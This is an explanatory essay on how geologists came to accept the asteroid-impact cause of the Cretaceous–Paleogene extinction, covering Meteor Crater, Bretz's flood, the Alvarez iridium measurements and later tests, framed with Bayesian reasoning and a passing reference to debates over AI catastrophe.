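# The evidence that led geologists to accept extinction by asteroid impact, and its bearing on AI catastrophe claims

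## Why did an extinction caused by an impact seem so unlikely before 1980?

The Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction, about 66 million years ago, was a mass extinction, the loss of a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time. It killed all the dinosaurs except the birds. Geologists locate it at the K–Pg boundary, the layer that separates Cretaceous from Paleogene rocks. Older texts call this the K–T or C–T boundary and date it to 65 million years ago. Most Earth scientists now accept that a large asteroid struck at that time and was the main cause of the extinction. In 1980 most of them doubted it, even after a team at Berkeley reported that the boundary layer was rich in iridium, a metal more common in meteorites than in Earth's crust. How they changed their minds is relevant whenever experts have to judge a claim of catastrophe, as in the current dispute over whether advanced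 AI could cause one.

Species died out both at sea and on land. Olsen (1986), in *Impact Theory*, cites estimates that 17 per cent of marine animal families died out, which he converts to perhaps 54 per cent of marine genera and 85 per cent of marine species. The ammonites (shelled relatives of the squid), the pterosaurs and the large marine reptiles all disappeared, as did perhaps all but one species of planktonic foraminifera (single-celled sea organisms with tiny shells). Brysse (2003), in *'Off-Limits to No One'?*, a history of how vertebrate paleontologists received the impact theory, says about 70 per cent of all species died out.

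Geologists date such an event by putting rocks in order and then finding their ages. Sediment settles in layers, so in undisturbed rock a lower bed is older than the bed above it. Fossils of a widespread but short-lived species identify beds of the same age in different countries, and foraminifera are useful for this because they are so abundant. Geologists get ages in years mostly from volcanic ash and lava between the beds, which contain radioactive elements that have decayed at known rates since the rock formed.

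Most published fossil data placed an extinction only within an "age", a unit of about five million years, and the last age of the Cretaceous lasted about eight million. As Olsen points out, losses spread over all eight million years would not count as a catastrophe and perhaps not even as a mass extinction. With data that coarse, nobody could tell a sudden disaster from a long decline, and explanations multiplied. Some paleontologists favoured slow cooling or warming, a falling sea level or competition from mammals, while others proposed massive volcanic eruptions or radiation from an exploding star. According to Brysse, scientists had proposed hundreds of causes by 1980, none of which could be tested in practice, and most paleontologists thought they might never find the answer.

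### Two claims and a rule for weighing them

The asteroid theory combines two claims. The impact claim is that a large asteroid or comet struck Earth at the K–Pg boundary. The extinction claim is that this impact was the main cause of the mass extinction. The extinction claim requires the impact claim to be true, and it also requires that the deaths fit the date of the impact and that the impact was able to kill across the whole planet. A geologist could therefore accept the impact and still believe that the dinosaurs were dying out for other reasons. Brysse found that most vertebrate paleontologists came to hold this view.

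How far a piece of evidence should move someone depends on where that person starts. A prior is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two, and it takes its simplest form with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

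Suppose that a geologist puts the odds of an impact at the boundary at 1 to 100 and then learns of a trace that is 1,000 times as probable with an impact as without one:

1/100 × 1,000 = 10, which is odds of 10 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 91 per cent

A colleague who starts at 1 to 1,000,000 and accepts the same ratio finishes at 1 to 1,000, still confident that nothing fell.

Starting odds of about 1 to 100 had some basis in astronomy. The Berkeley team expected about one large impact per 100 million years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Asteroid*. At that rate, the chance of one in any given million years is about 1 per cent. Many geologists behaved as though the odds were far longer, partly because of the history of their subject.

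### Catastrophism and uniformitarianism

Around 1800, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier convinced his contemporaries that animals such as the mammoth had died out. He blamed these losses on sudden "revolutions" of the globe. In the rocks around Paris, he had found beds of sea shells alternating with beds of freshwater or land animals, with sharp breaks between them. His view was a form of catastrophism, which holds that sudden, violent events shaped much of Earth's history.

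In *Principles of Geology* (three volumes, 1830–1833), Charles Lyell argued that causes people can watch at work today, such as rivers, earthquakes and volcanoes, could explain the whole geological record given enough time. Most geologists at the time could accept much of this. But nearly all of them disagreed with his claim that these causes had always acted with the same magnitude as now, as Darwin Online's *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology* explains. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell coined the word "uniformitarianism" in 1832 for one part of Lyell's doctrine. *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences* (Romano, 2015) traces how later writers extended the word to his entire system.

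In 1965 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould again separated two meanings of uniformitarianism. The first is a method of reasoning from present geological processes to past ones, based on the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. The second is a claim that the rates and conditions of geological change have also stayed much the same. This claim includes gradualism, the idea that change is slow and steady. An asteroid falls under the same laws of motion now as it did in the Cretaceous, so an impact is consistent with the method and conflicts only with the claim about rates.

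Lyell's own critics had seen that constant laws of nature don't rule out rare, violent events. Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, quotes the geologist Roderick Murchison, who agreed with Lyell that nature's laws are constant but saw signs in the rocks that causes had at intervals acted far more intensely than any that humans have witnessed. In 1869 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the point with the example of a clock whose works run with perfect regularity, even though someone could rig the hammer that strikes the hours to blow up a barrel of gunpowder.

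Accounts differ on how strong a hold gradualism had on geologists. Rampino's *Reexamining Lyell's Laws* repeats the usual account, that modern geology took its core ideas from Lyell. Dresow disputes this, citing evidence that strict uniformitarians were a minority in the United States and continental Europe until Lyell's reputation revived in the 1940s. As late as 1929, for example, the American paleontologist Edward Berry complained that he could not shake his colleagues' belief in periodic upheavals of the crust. If Dresow is right, the gradualism of 1980 was a fairly recent orthodoxy and cannot by itself explain why geologists rejected impacts and giant floods in the decades before.

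Another obstacle, according to Marvin's *Impact, and Its Implications for Geology*, was that impacts come from outside the Earth. James Hutton, the eighteenth-century founder of the tradition that Lyell took up, had ruled out explanations that relied on powers foreign to the globe. Berry's opponents believed in upheavals that rose from within the Earth, so a geologist could accept those and still resist the idea of an impact. Lyell wrote only a few paragraphs about meteorites in forty years of publishing, and the meteorites that fell in his lifetime barely marked the soil. The Moon's craters did little to make impacts seem more likely, because most researchers thought they were volcanoes, as Koeberl relates in *Craters on the Moon from Galileo to Wegener*. When the astronomer Richard Proctor suggested in 1873 that impacts had made some of them, one reply was that Earth should then have impact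 craters too, and plainly had none.

### Meteor Crater

Meteor Crater, in the desert of northern Arizona, is an impact crater about three quarters of a mile wide and nearly 600 feet deep from the rim. Some ten tons of meteoritic iron lay on the ground around it. Grove Karl Gilbert of the US Geological Survey, among the most respected American geologists of his time, surveyed it in 1891, expecting to confirm an impact.

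*The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896) considered whether the crater and the iron might lie together by accident. From the 165 meteorite falls on record in the United States, Gilbert estimated that if the two were unconnected, they were at least 800 times as likely to lie apart as together. He warned that this did not make a causal link 800 times as probable as an accident. In modern terms, he had estimated something close to a likelihood ratio and recognized that it was not the posterior odds.

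Gilbert devised two tests for the "star" that should lie buried under the crater floor. If it filled part of the hole, the volume of rock in the rim would exceed that of the remaining hollow. He thought a crater of this size probably required a projectile 1,500 feet across, with a volume of about 60 million cubic yards, but his survey gave 82 million cubic yards for both the rim and the hollow. The second test used magnetism, since a large mass of iron should deflect a compass needle. The readings hardly varied from station to station. Gilbert tested the instruments near iron cannon of known weight at the Washington Navy Yard and calculated that an iron sphere 1,500 feet across would have to lie at least 50 miles down to escape detection.

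He concluded that volcanic steam had blown the hole open. Hundreds of volcanic vents lay within fifty miles, and in 1888 a steam explosion at Bandai in Japan had dug a crater with nineteen times the volume. He also cited Lonar Lake in India, a round basin in the lava fields known as the Deccan Traps. The geologists who described it thought only a volcanic explosion could explain it. Geologists now recognise Lonar as an impact crater.

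Both tests assumed that the meteorite had survived in one piece. Rosen (2015), in *Benchmarks*, gives its probable speed as 12 to 16 kilometres per second. A collision at that speed turns most of the projectile to vapour, so an impact should leave a crater with no iron mass beneath it. Gilbert's error was in the likelihoods rather than the prior, since he had leaned towards an impact from the start. He treated the missing iron as strong evidence against an impact when it was nearly worthless as evidence. A colleague, Edwin Howell, had suggested that the iron pieces might once have sat inside a much larger stony body, too weakly magnetic to disturb the compass, and Gilbert granted that this reopened the question.

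His colleagues were less open. In 1905 the lawyer and mining investor Daniel Barringer and his partner Benjamin Tilghman published new evidence for an impact. They had found sandstone crushed to a flour so fine that it left no grit between the teeth, debris on the rim in the reverse of its original order, and meteorites mixed in with that debris. The Geological Survey chose to ignore this evidence, according to *The Meteor Crater, Arizona*, a history of the dispute. Barringer did not help his case by insulting Gilbert in most of his papers and sharing Gilbert's mistake about the buried iron. He and his backers spent more than 600,000 dollars searching for that iron. Barringer was near the end of his life when the astronomer Forest Moulton calculated for him that the meteorite had mostly vaporised.

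The discovery of the mineral coesite persuaded geologists that an impact had made the crater. In the late 1950s Eugene Shoemaker, also of the Geological Survey, compared the crater with one left by a 1.2-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada and found the same overturned layers and shattered bedrock. He sent samples of the sandstone to the mineralogist Edward Chao. Chao, Shoemaker and Madsen (1960) reported in *First natural occurrence of coesite* that the rock held abundant coesite, a form of silica that needs very high pressure to form and that nobody had found outside a laboratory. Steam explosions do not reach such pressures. Geologists could now look for coesite at other suspected craters in quartz-bearing rock.

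Sixty-nine years had passed since Gilbert's survey. Marvin thinks that if Gilbert had found the buried meteorite he was looking for, geologists around the world might have been hunting for impact craters by 1900. Instead, only a few scattered people worked on the subject for half a century. The belief that impacts were improbable therefore helped keep the number of known craters low, which in turn made impacts look improbable.

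### Bretz's flood

Geologists also resisted catastrophic explanations that involved nothing from space. In 1923 J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, proposed that an immense flood had carved the Channeled Scabland of eastern Washington State, a region of bare basalt with dry canyons, abandoned waterfalls, and gravel bars high above the valley floors. *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) describes the argument that followed. By 1925 Bretz had a figure of nearly two million cubic metres per second, or about 160 cubic kilometres a day, for the flow of water through one narrow gap.

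In January 1927 the Geological Society of Washington devoted a whole meeting to Bretz's flood hypothesis. After Bretz spoke to an audience mainly from the Geological Survey, several members of the audience delivered prepared criticisms. W. C. Alden, who had never visited the area, objected that the hypothesis required too much water and too little time for all the channels to form. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warming climate nor a volcano under the ice sheet could have released water that fast.

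Gilluly's objection was fair against the two sources that Bretz had suggested, but it left the waterfalls and gravel bars unexplained. Glacial Lake Missoula, a vanished lake in Montana, was a better source. Joseph Pardee of the Geological Survey had described it in 1910, and it had held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water behind an ice dam. Pardee wrote to Bretz in 1925 to suggest it, and Bretz resisted at first but adopted it by 1928. At the rate of flow Bretz had published, the lake would have taken about twelve days to empty.

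Opinion began to turn in 1940, when Pardee described gravel ripple marks on the old lake floor. They were up to 15 metres high and up to 150 metres apart, and only a sudden and violent draining of the lake could explain them. In 1956 Bretz and two co-workers used new maps to show giant ripples on many of the scabland bars, including one that Richard Foster Flint of Yale, his most formidable critic, had classed as an ordinary river terrace. Bretz received the Geological Society of America's highest medal in 1979, fifty-six years after he first proposed the flood.

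Baker blames the long delay on Lyell's uniformitarianism. Dresow, however, found that strict uniformitarians were a minority in America in the 1920s. The two claims can be partly reconciled, because a geologist who believed in slow upheavals of the crust might still have rejected a flood that lasted days. The objections of 1927 were mostly about water and time, which suggests that the lack of a mechanism contributed at least as much to the delay as any doctrine did.

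### A meteorite for the dinosaurs

In January 1956, the *Journal of Paleontology* published *Dinosaur Extinction* (De Laubenfels, 1956), which proposed that an impact caused the extinction. De Laubenfels started from the 1908 explosion of a meteorite over Tunguska in Siberia, which scorched and flattened the forest over a wide area. He argued that a larger body would have produced winds hot enough to kill over a far wider area.

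The biologist Max Walker de Laubenfels based his case for an impact on which animals had died and which had survived. According to Perkins, who studies how culture influences the historical sciences, de Laubenfels argued that dinosaurs, pterosaurs and the great marine reptiles called mosasaurs were the most exposed to a brief, intense heat. Mammals, birds and smaller reptiles could have sheltered from it or lived beyond its reach. Plants would have burned and then grown back from roots and seeds, which fitted the lack of any great change in the flora. He rejected the rival climatic theories because a worldwide cooling should have killed off palms and snakes, and a long warming should have driven species towards the poles, for which he saw little evidence. He asked only that paleontologists add impact to the hypotheses under discussion.

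De Laubenfels's hypothesis received almost no attention. He had half expected this and remarked that American scientists would find the danger less preposterous if the Siberian meteorite had struck the United States. Perkins builds on this remark, arguing that Cold War fears later made sudden annihilation easier to believe in. Another, plainer explanation is that de Laubenfels's evidence was weak. Paleontologists already knew which groups had died out and which had survived when he fitted a heat wave to the pattern, and other stories could fit it about as well, so the likelihood ratio in favour of his was close to one. The extinction was also his only evidence that a meteorite had struck at the end of the Cretaceous, so anyone who doubted that an impact had caused the extinction had no other reason to believe that one had happened.

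### What the doubters had right

Even Bretz, while defending his flood, conceded that "geology is plagued with extravagant ideas" that spring from faulty observation. Most strange ideas are false, and the end of the dinosaurs had attracted hundreds of them, so it was sensible to demand a physical trace of an impact, even though a low prior delays acceptance of the strange ideas that are true. Geologists had known since 1960 that coesite could be such a trace, but nobody had reported it or anything comparable from the K–Pg boundary.

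Before 1980, no one knew of a crater of the right age. According to Earth magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?*, this remained the main obstacle to agreement for years afterward. But a 66-million-year-old crater could easily have been hidden or destroyed, so not finding one was weaker evidence against an impact than it seemed. Seas cover some 70 per cent of the planet, sediment buries old craters, and much of the Cretaceous ocean floor has since sunk back into Earth's interior.

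The doubters' best argument came from fossils. Many microscopic sea creatures seemed to flourish up to the boundary and then vanish, but the dinosaurs, as Brysse explains, appeared to dwindle over the last few million years of the Cretaceous, and some experts believed they had died out before it ended. An asteroid could not have caused a decline that began long before it arrived. The evidence for that decline was thin, but it was the evidence people had. Dale Russell, a dinosaur specialist whom Brysse quotes, put the number of dinosaur skeletal fragments known worldwide from the last nine million years of the period at 311, or about one for every 29,000 years. The decline was an objection to the claim that an impact caused the extinction, not to the impact itself, so even a crater of exactly the right age would not have answered it.

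## What did the iridium layer show, and how was it tested?

The first physical trace of an impact at the K–Pg boundary came from an unrelated study. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was tracing reversals of Earth's magnetic field in the limestone near Gubbio, in the Italian Apennines. The limestone had formed slowly on a deep sea floor from the remains of plankton and about 5 per cent clay. A bed of clay about one centimetre thick interrupts it at the boundary. Geologists at the time thought the rock record had a gap at the boundary everywhere in the world, according to *The historical record in the Scaglia limestone at Gubbio*, but the Gubbio beds seemed to continue across it without a break.

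Anyone with a hand lens can see the extinction at the clay layer. Foraminifera about a millimetre across fill the limestone right up to the clay. Above it they are gone, and the first new species is too small to see with the lens.

No one knew how long the clay had taken to settle. The simplest explanation for the layer was that the plankton had died, so for about 5,000 years few shells fell to the sea floor while rivers kept washing clay into the sea. Walter and his father, the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez, thought they could estimate the time from the iridium in the clay. Most of Earth's own iridium probably sank into the core with molten iron, so much of the little that reaches the sea floor comes from meteorite dust, which falls at a fairly steady rate. The longer a given amount of clay took to build up, the more iridium it should hold. They took the problem to Frank Asaro and Helen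 Michel, nuclear chemists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

Asaro and Michel used neutron activation analysis, which detects tiny amounts of an element by making it radioactive. They dissolved the limestone in dilute nitric acid to leave the clay, then put the clay in a nuclear reactor, where its atoms absorbed slow neutrons. An atom of iridium-191 that absorbs a neutron becomes iridium-192, which has a half-life of 74 days and gives off gamma rays at particular energies. In one typical run, they waited 40 days for shorter-lived radioactivity to fade and then counted gamma rays for about 16 hours. They calculated the amount of iridium in the sample by comparing the count at iridium's energies with the count from a known amount of iridium. Iridium suits the method because it absorbs slow neutrons very readily.

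Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, first measured 28 elements in twelve samples from two gorges near Gubbio. Across the boundary, 27 of the elements rose and fell together, with none reaching twice the level expected from the average pattern, while iridium rose about thirtyfold. In further samples from five sites in the region, the background iridium level was about 0.3 parts per billion up to the last Cretaceous bed. Iridium peaked at 9.1 parts per billion in the red upper half of the boundary clay and returned to the background level within a metre above it.

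These figures are for the clay alone, after acid has removed the limestone. Luis Alvarez's *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts* (1987) gives a 300-fold rise at Gubbio, because by then the laboratory was measuring whole rock. Ordinary limestone there is about 5 per cent clay and the boundary bed about 50 per cent, which accounts for the extra factor of ten. The 30-fold figure is fairer, since the larger one partly reflects the shells missing from the boundary bed.

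The method failed to measure how long the clay bed took to form. Thirty times the usual iridium would have meant that clay settled thirty times more slowly than usual, but only while this bed formed. Asaro, Michel and colleagues (1980) admitted in *Results of a Dating Attempt* that they never worked out exactly how long that took.

### Looking for an ordinary explanation

To check whether clay simply attracts iridium, the team tested two thin clay layers from lower in the Gubbio limestone, 0.85 and 1.73 metres below the boundary, and detected no iridium in either.

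The anomaly might also have been local, so the researchers analysed rocks from Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen. The Danish sediments had formed in much shallower water, among corals and shellfish, but they also have a thin clay layer at the boundary. Iridium in that clay was about 160 times the background level. A third set of samples, from Woodside Creek in New Zealand, showed a rise of about twenty times. The New Zealand figure compares whole rocks and the other two compare clay residues, so the three cannot be used to rank the sites by how much iridium fell on them. They show that the enrichment reached both hemispheres.

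Seawater was another possible source, if a change in its chemistry had made dissolved iridium settle out all at once. The Danish layer held about 72 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre. The team filtered seawater from off the California coast and detected no iridium, so the water held at most 4 × 10⁻¹³ grams per gram. A column of such water 100 metres deep, their upper estimate for the Danish sea, would hold no more than 4 billionths of a gram per square centimetre, about one-eighteenth of the amount in the layer. The sediments just above the clay were also not unusually poor in iridium, as they should have been if the sea had suddenly lost it.

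Alternatively, currents might have swept away the clay and left the heavier meteorite dust behind. But this would have had to happen in both Italy and Denmark at the time of the extinctions, and at no other time that Alvarez and colleagues had sampled. They thought this too contrived, although they conceded that they could not definitely rule out either explanation, currents or seawater.

The other elements in the clay helped narrow down the source of the iridium. Earth's crust contains less than 0.1 parts per billion of iridium, so crustal rock could not have enriched the clay without raising the other 27 elements far more than the chemists observed. Carbonaceous chondrites, a primitive kind of meteorite, contain about 500 parts per billion. A small amount of chondrite could supply the iridium without raising any other element more than observed, except nickel. The team suggested that the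 missing nickel had dissolved in the sea. Some nickel and chromium ores are as rich in iridium as meteorites, but the Danish clay had too little of either metal for its iridium to have come from them. Rocks from the upper mantle, with less than 20 parts per billion, also seemed too poor in iridium to be the source. Critics soon proposed that it came from volcanoes fed from deeper in the mantle.

### Two tests for a supernova

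Several scientists had already proposed that a nearby supernova, an exploding star, caused the extinction, and such an explosion might also have deposited iridium on Earth. The team calculated from the amount of iridium at Gubbio that the star would have had to explode about a tenth of a light year from the Sun. They put the probability of this happening in the past 100 million years at about one in a billion, but still tested the hypothesis's predictions in the laboratory.

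The team first tested for plutonium-244. According to the astrophysics of the time, a supernova should eject about one atom of it for every thousand atoms of iridium. Its half-life is about 80 million years, so more than half of any that arrived with the iridium would still be in the clay. Any present when Earth formed would have decayed to an unmeasurable amount after 58 half-lives. The team separated plutonium from batches of boundary clay and irradiated it. They found no plutonium-244, although their method could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. To check that they would recognise it, they had also added about 20 trillionths of a gram to one sample, where they did detect it.

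Alvarez and colleagues did not regard the absence of plutonium-244 as conclusive evidence against a supernova, because the sea might have separated the plutonium from the iridium. Later astrophysics has weakened the test further. Wang, Clark and colleagues (2021) note that model calculations disfavour supernovae as the source of the plutonium-244 in recent deep-sea sediments, and they consider an earlier kilonova, an explosion that follows the merger of two neutron stars. According to the Australian National University's *Deep-sea analysis deepens the mystery of rare ancient cosmic explosion* (2026), the source was either an especially large supernova or a collision between neutron stars. If ordinary supernovae make little plutonium-244, its absence from the Gubbio clay is poor evidence against one. But rapid neutron capture produces both plutonium and most iridium, so a supernova that made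 no plutonium would be an unlikely source of the iridium.

The second, stronger test used iridium's two stable isotopes. Throughout the solar system, 37.3 per cent of iridium is iridium-191 and 62.7 per cent is iridium-193, because the cloud that formed the Sun and planets was well mixed. A single supernova could produce a ratio that differed from this by as much as a factor of two. The team developed a new version of neutron activation to measure both isotopes, and found that the ratio in the boundary clay differed from that of ordinary iridium by 0.03 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.65 per cent. The iridium had therefore almost certainly come from within the solar system. Because that includes Earth, the result could not distinguish an asteroid from a source inside the planet.

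### From iridium to an asteroid

Luis Alvarez spent the summer of 1979 looking for the source of the iridium. Asaro remembered him proposing a new theory once or twice a week for six weeks and refuting each one himself. The source had to deposit the iridium, cause the extinctions, and be likely to occur within 65 million years or so. Only the impact of an asteroid about 10 kilometres across met all three conditions. It would have thrown up enough dust to darken the planet for several years and stop photosynthesis.

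He had discarded every source that could not have caused the extinction, so the asteroid's ability to explain the extinction was not extra evidence that it had struck. The iridium was evidence for an impact whether or not the impact killed anything. Neither De Laubenfels in 1956 nor the chemist Harold Urey, who blamed a comet for the extinction in 1973, had similar evidence.

Luis Alvarez relied on timing to support the extinction claim. The large foraminifera at Gubbio are about equally common through the top 30 metres of Cretaceous limestone and stop within a millimetre of the clay. Since 30 metres is 30,000 millimetres, he put the odds against a coincidence at 30,000 to one. Like Gilbert's figure for Meteor Crater, these odds are evidence only against coincidence, not against rival causes. Under the older explanation, the clay would also start exactly where the plankton died, because their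 death produced it. The iridium in the clay was harder to explain that way.

How often such an asteroid should hit was a matter of astronomy. Ernst Öpik had calculated that any one asteroid whose orbit crosses Earth's will collide with Earth after about 200 million years on average. Astronomers estimated that about 700 of these asteroids were more than a kilometre wide. Their number falls roughly with the square of the diameter, which leaves about seven wider than 10 kilometres:

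200 million years / 7 ≈ 30 million years between impacts

Eugene Shoemaker, who had helped settle the origin of Meteor Crater, calculated more carefully that an impact of this size happens on average once every 100 million years, and the team adopted his figure. Richard Grieve, a specialist in impact craters, found no conflict between this figure and the craters known on Earth. At that rate, one would expect such an impact during the age of the dinosaurs, which lasted about 140 million years.

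### Four estimates of its size

The team's first estimate of the asteroid's size used the iridium at Gubbio. Multiplying the iridium under each square centimetre (s) by the surface area of the Earth (A) gives the total that fell, and dividing by the fraction of a chondrite that is iridium (f) gives the mass of the body that brought it:

M = sA/f

M = (8 × 10⁻⁹ g/cm² × 5.1 × 10¹⁸ cm²) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁶ g

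The published figure is slightly lower, 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams, probably because the inputs in print are rounded. It assumes that all of the asteroid's iridium spread around the world. To allow for material that fell back near the crater, the team turned to Krakatoa, the Indonesian volcano that exploded in 1883. It threw up about 18 cubic kilometres of material, of which about 4 reached the stratosphere, a fraction of 0.22:

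7.4 × 10¹⁶ g / 0.22 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ g

At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is 6.6 kilometres across. Starting from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ grams instead gives 6.9 kilometres. The difference is small because the diameter depends on the cube root of the mass. The Danish clay had about ten times as much iridium as the Italian, for reasons nobody understood, and the same method gave an asteroid 14 kilometres across.

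The second estimate came from how often asteroids hit Earth. There had been five great extinctions in 570 million years, or roughly one every 100 million, and asteroids that hit about that often are about 10 kilometres wide. The estimate assumes that impacts caused the other extinctions as well, which was part of what the team hoped to show.

For the third estimate, they assumed that the clay itself was the fallen dust. The layer weighs about 2.5 grams per square centimetre and half of it is clay, which comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁸ grams of clay over the whole Earth. Dividing by 0.22 gives the total mass thrown up. Dividing again by 60, Grieve's estimate of how many times its own mass an asteroid excavates, gives an asteroid of 4.8 × 10¹⁷ grams, which would be 7.5 kilometres across.

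The fourth estimate was closer to a check, because the team could not get a precise size from it. If Krakatoa's dust dimmed the Sun by about 3 per cent, a thousand times as much dust would cut sunlight to about 10⁻¹³ of normal, or perhaps to a tenth of full moonlight if scattering is included. Either level would stop photosynthesis. The team said they would have had to give up the hypothesis if the figures had disagreed badly.

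The team concluded that the asteroid was 10 ± 4 kilometres across. Three of its four methods relied on Krakatoa, though it presented all four as independent. The first and third even used the same figure from Krakatoa, 0.22, which the team admitted was the only number available. Agreement within the stated range was also easier to reach than it looks, because a body 14 kilometres wide has almost thirteen times the mass of one 6 kilometres wide.

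Some of the inputs later changed. By 1987 Luis Alvarez had iridium measurements from about 75 sites, which implied a worldwide total of about half a million tons and a diameter close to 10 kilometres, without relying on Krakatoa data. He also described the boundary clay as one part chondrite to ten parts crust. Using ten instead of sixty raises the third estimate from 7.5 to nearly 14 kilometres. It also reduces a discrepancy the team had noted in 1980. Chondrite diluted sixtyfold should contain about 8 parts per billion of iridium, but the Danish clay residue had 65.

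### What the team predicted

The team drew several predictions from the hypothesis. Iridium should be abundant wherever the boundary layer had survived. The boundary clay should also differ in composition from the clay in the limestone above and below, because it had come from somewhere else. The team had already confirmed this second prediction in Denmark, where the clays above and below closely resembled each other but not the boundary clay.

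Alvarez and colleagues also made a riskier prediction, that magnetic dating in the San Juan Basin of New Mexico would turn out to be wrong in appearing to show that dinosaurs had outlived the foraminifera of Gubbio.

They also wanted to find the crater, which Grieve estimated would be about 200 kilometres wide. Only three known craters were at least 100 kilometres wide. Two were hundreds of millions of years too old, and the third, Popigai in Siberia, was probably both too young and too small. If the asteroid had landed in the ocean, they were unlikely to find its crater.

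Finally, the other great extinctions might also have iridium layers. Shoemaker warned that an icy comet could cause the same destruction and leave little iridium, so a missing layer would not count against the hypothesis, and the prediction was almost impossible to refute. Seven years later Luis Alvarez conceded that searches at the other four major extinctions had gone less well than he had hoped, although iridium had been found near two smaller ones.

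### Other laboratories and other rocks

The Dutch paleontologist Jan Smit nearly found the iridium first. He was studying foraminifera at Caravaca in south-eastern Spain, where he had collected samples in 1975, and in 1977 he had about a hundred of them analysed at Delft. In *The section of the Barranco del Gredero (Caravaca, SE Spain)* (Smit, 2004), he recalls that a red layer three millimetres thick was 15 to 250 times richer than normal in nickel, chromium and several other elements. The Delft method was not sensitive enough to detect the iridium. After the Italian result became known, Jan Hertogen of Ghent University looked for iridium with a better technique and found it in the same layer.

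Smit and Hertogen published their result in *Nature* in May 1980, a month before the Berkeley paper in *Science*. According to Zientzia.eus' *Detective Smit seeks the imprint of shock theory*, Smit has never claimed the theory as his own, because the Alvarezes were the first to connect the iridium with an asteroid. He and Hertogen knew what they were looking for, so their test was not blind. But Smit had collected his samples years before anyone had a reason to care about iridium, and a different laboratory measured them. Berkeley then confirmed the result on a sample he sent.

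In the same year Ramachandran Ganapathy, a chemist at the Baker Chemical Company, measured nine metals in the Danish clay and concluded that it contained meteorite material. Chondrites contain platinum, gold and similar metals in characteristic proportions, so the match should be close. Asaro and colleagues set his figures beside their own:

| Ratio by weight in the Danish clay | Ganapathy | Asaro and colleagues | Chondrites |
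|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum to iridium | 0.40 | 2.24 | 1.98 |
| Gold to iridium | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Nickel to iridium | 6,200 | 16,600 | 20,000 |
| Cobalt to iridium | 820 | 2,070 | 1,010 |

The Berkeley ratios for platinum and gold are close to those for chondrites. Ganapathy's ratios are all lower, and the two laboratories differ more than fivefold on platinum. Material from Earth's crust should have raised the ratios above the chondrite values, so his low ratios don't fit well with a simple mixture of meteorite and crust. Frank Kyte and colleagues provided better support in 1985, when they found chondritic proportions of all the platinum-group metals at Caravaca.

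Karl Turekian of Yale proposed a test that he expected to count against an impact. The ratio of osmium-187 to osmium-186 is about 1 in meteorites and at least 10 in crustal rocks. He and Jean-Marc Luck measured the ratio in the boundary clay and found that the osmium had not come from the crust. The result is more persuasive because a doubter designed the test, but Smit points out that osmium from Earth's mantle is practically indistinguishable from meteorite osmium. Chromium isotopes can distinguish the two sources, because their ratio is the same everywhere on Earth and different in meteorites. In 1998 Alexander Shukolyukov and Günter Lugmair found that the chromium at Caravaca matched that of carbonaceous chondrites. By then most geologists had already accepted the impact.

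In September 1980 every known iridium anomaly at the boundary was in rock that had formed under the sea, and some critics still suspected that ocean chemistry was the cause. Orth, Gilmore and colleagues largely answered that objection in *An Iridium Abundance Anomaly at the Palynological Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary* (1981). They had drilled into the Raton Basin of New Mexico, where the sediments had formed on land and in fresh water, so no change in seawater could have put iridium there. They found that iridium rose about 300-fold in a sharp spike. In the same centimetre of rock, which represents about 140 years, the pollen of flowering plants fell steeply relative to fern spores.

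In 1981, Smit and Gerard Klaver wrote in *Sanidine spherules at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary indicate a large impact event* that the impact hypothesis was "now accepted as respectable". Smit was hardly neutral, and calling a hypothesis respectable is a much weaker claim than saying it is accepted.

The iridium spike would be weak evidence about the extinction if similar spikes occurred every million years or so. Kyte and John Wasson examined cores from a part of the Pacific where sediment builds up extremely slowly. In 34 million years of sediment, only the K–Pg spike stood clearly above the background. Wherever researchers could check the magnetic record, the spike also fell within the same interval of reversed polarity. That interval lasted several hundred thousand years, so the match is consistent with a single worldwide event but doesn't prove that the iridium fell everywhere at once.

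### The blind test at Gubbio

The longest argument over the Gubbio iridium was about how far it spread through the rock. Charles Officer and Charles Drake of Dartmouth College believed that volcanoes had caused the extinctions. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Versus Berkeley* (1990) explains that both they and the impact theory's supporters considered the thickness of the iridium-rich band relevant. A narrow band would favour an impact, and a wide one would favour prolonged eruptions. The two sides could not agree on how wide it was, even when they sampled the same outcrop.

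Scientists proposed a blind test at a conference in Snowbird, Utah, in 1988. Members of both camps met near Gubbio in September 1989 and collected rock together, with Robert Ginsburg of the University of Miami as referee. Ginsburg's *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies* describes how he and his colleagues chose sixteen samples, including some from other places as placebos, ground them up and sent portions to six analysts without saying which was which. One of the six was Asaro, who had a stake in the answer but could not have known which powder came from the boundary.

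It was a good design, but the published abstract is frustratingly incomplete. Ginsburg writes that the results "have settled the controversy" without giving measurements or saying which side they favoured. The abstract alone does not justify concluding that Berkeley won, even though most geologists later sided with Berkeley on the impact.

Berkeley's own follow-up, *Iridium Profile for 10 Million Years Across the Cretaceous-Tertiary Boundary at Gubbio* (Alvarez, Asaro and Montanari, 1990), was not blind. It analysed 57 metres of rock, spanning ten million years, and found one iridium anomaly. Iridium averaged 3,000 parts per trillion in the centimetre of boundary clay, against a background of 12 to 13, with faint tails of 20 to 80 parts per trillion on either side. The Dartmouth group had therefore been right that the iridium extended beyond the clay. But burrowing animals can smear a thin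 layer through the mud around it, and long-lasting eruptions would not obviously concentrate so much of their iridium in a single centimetre.

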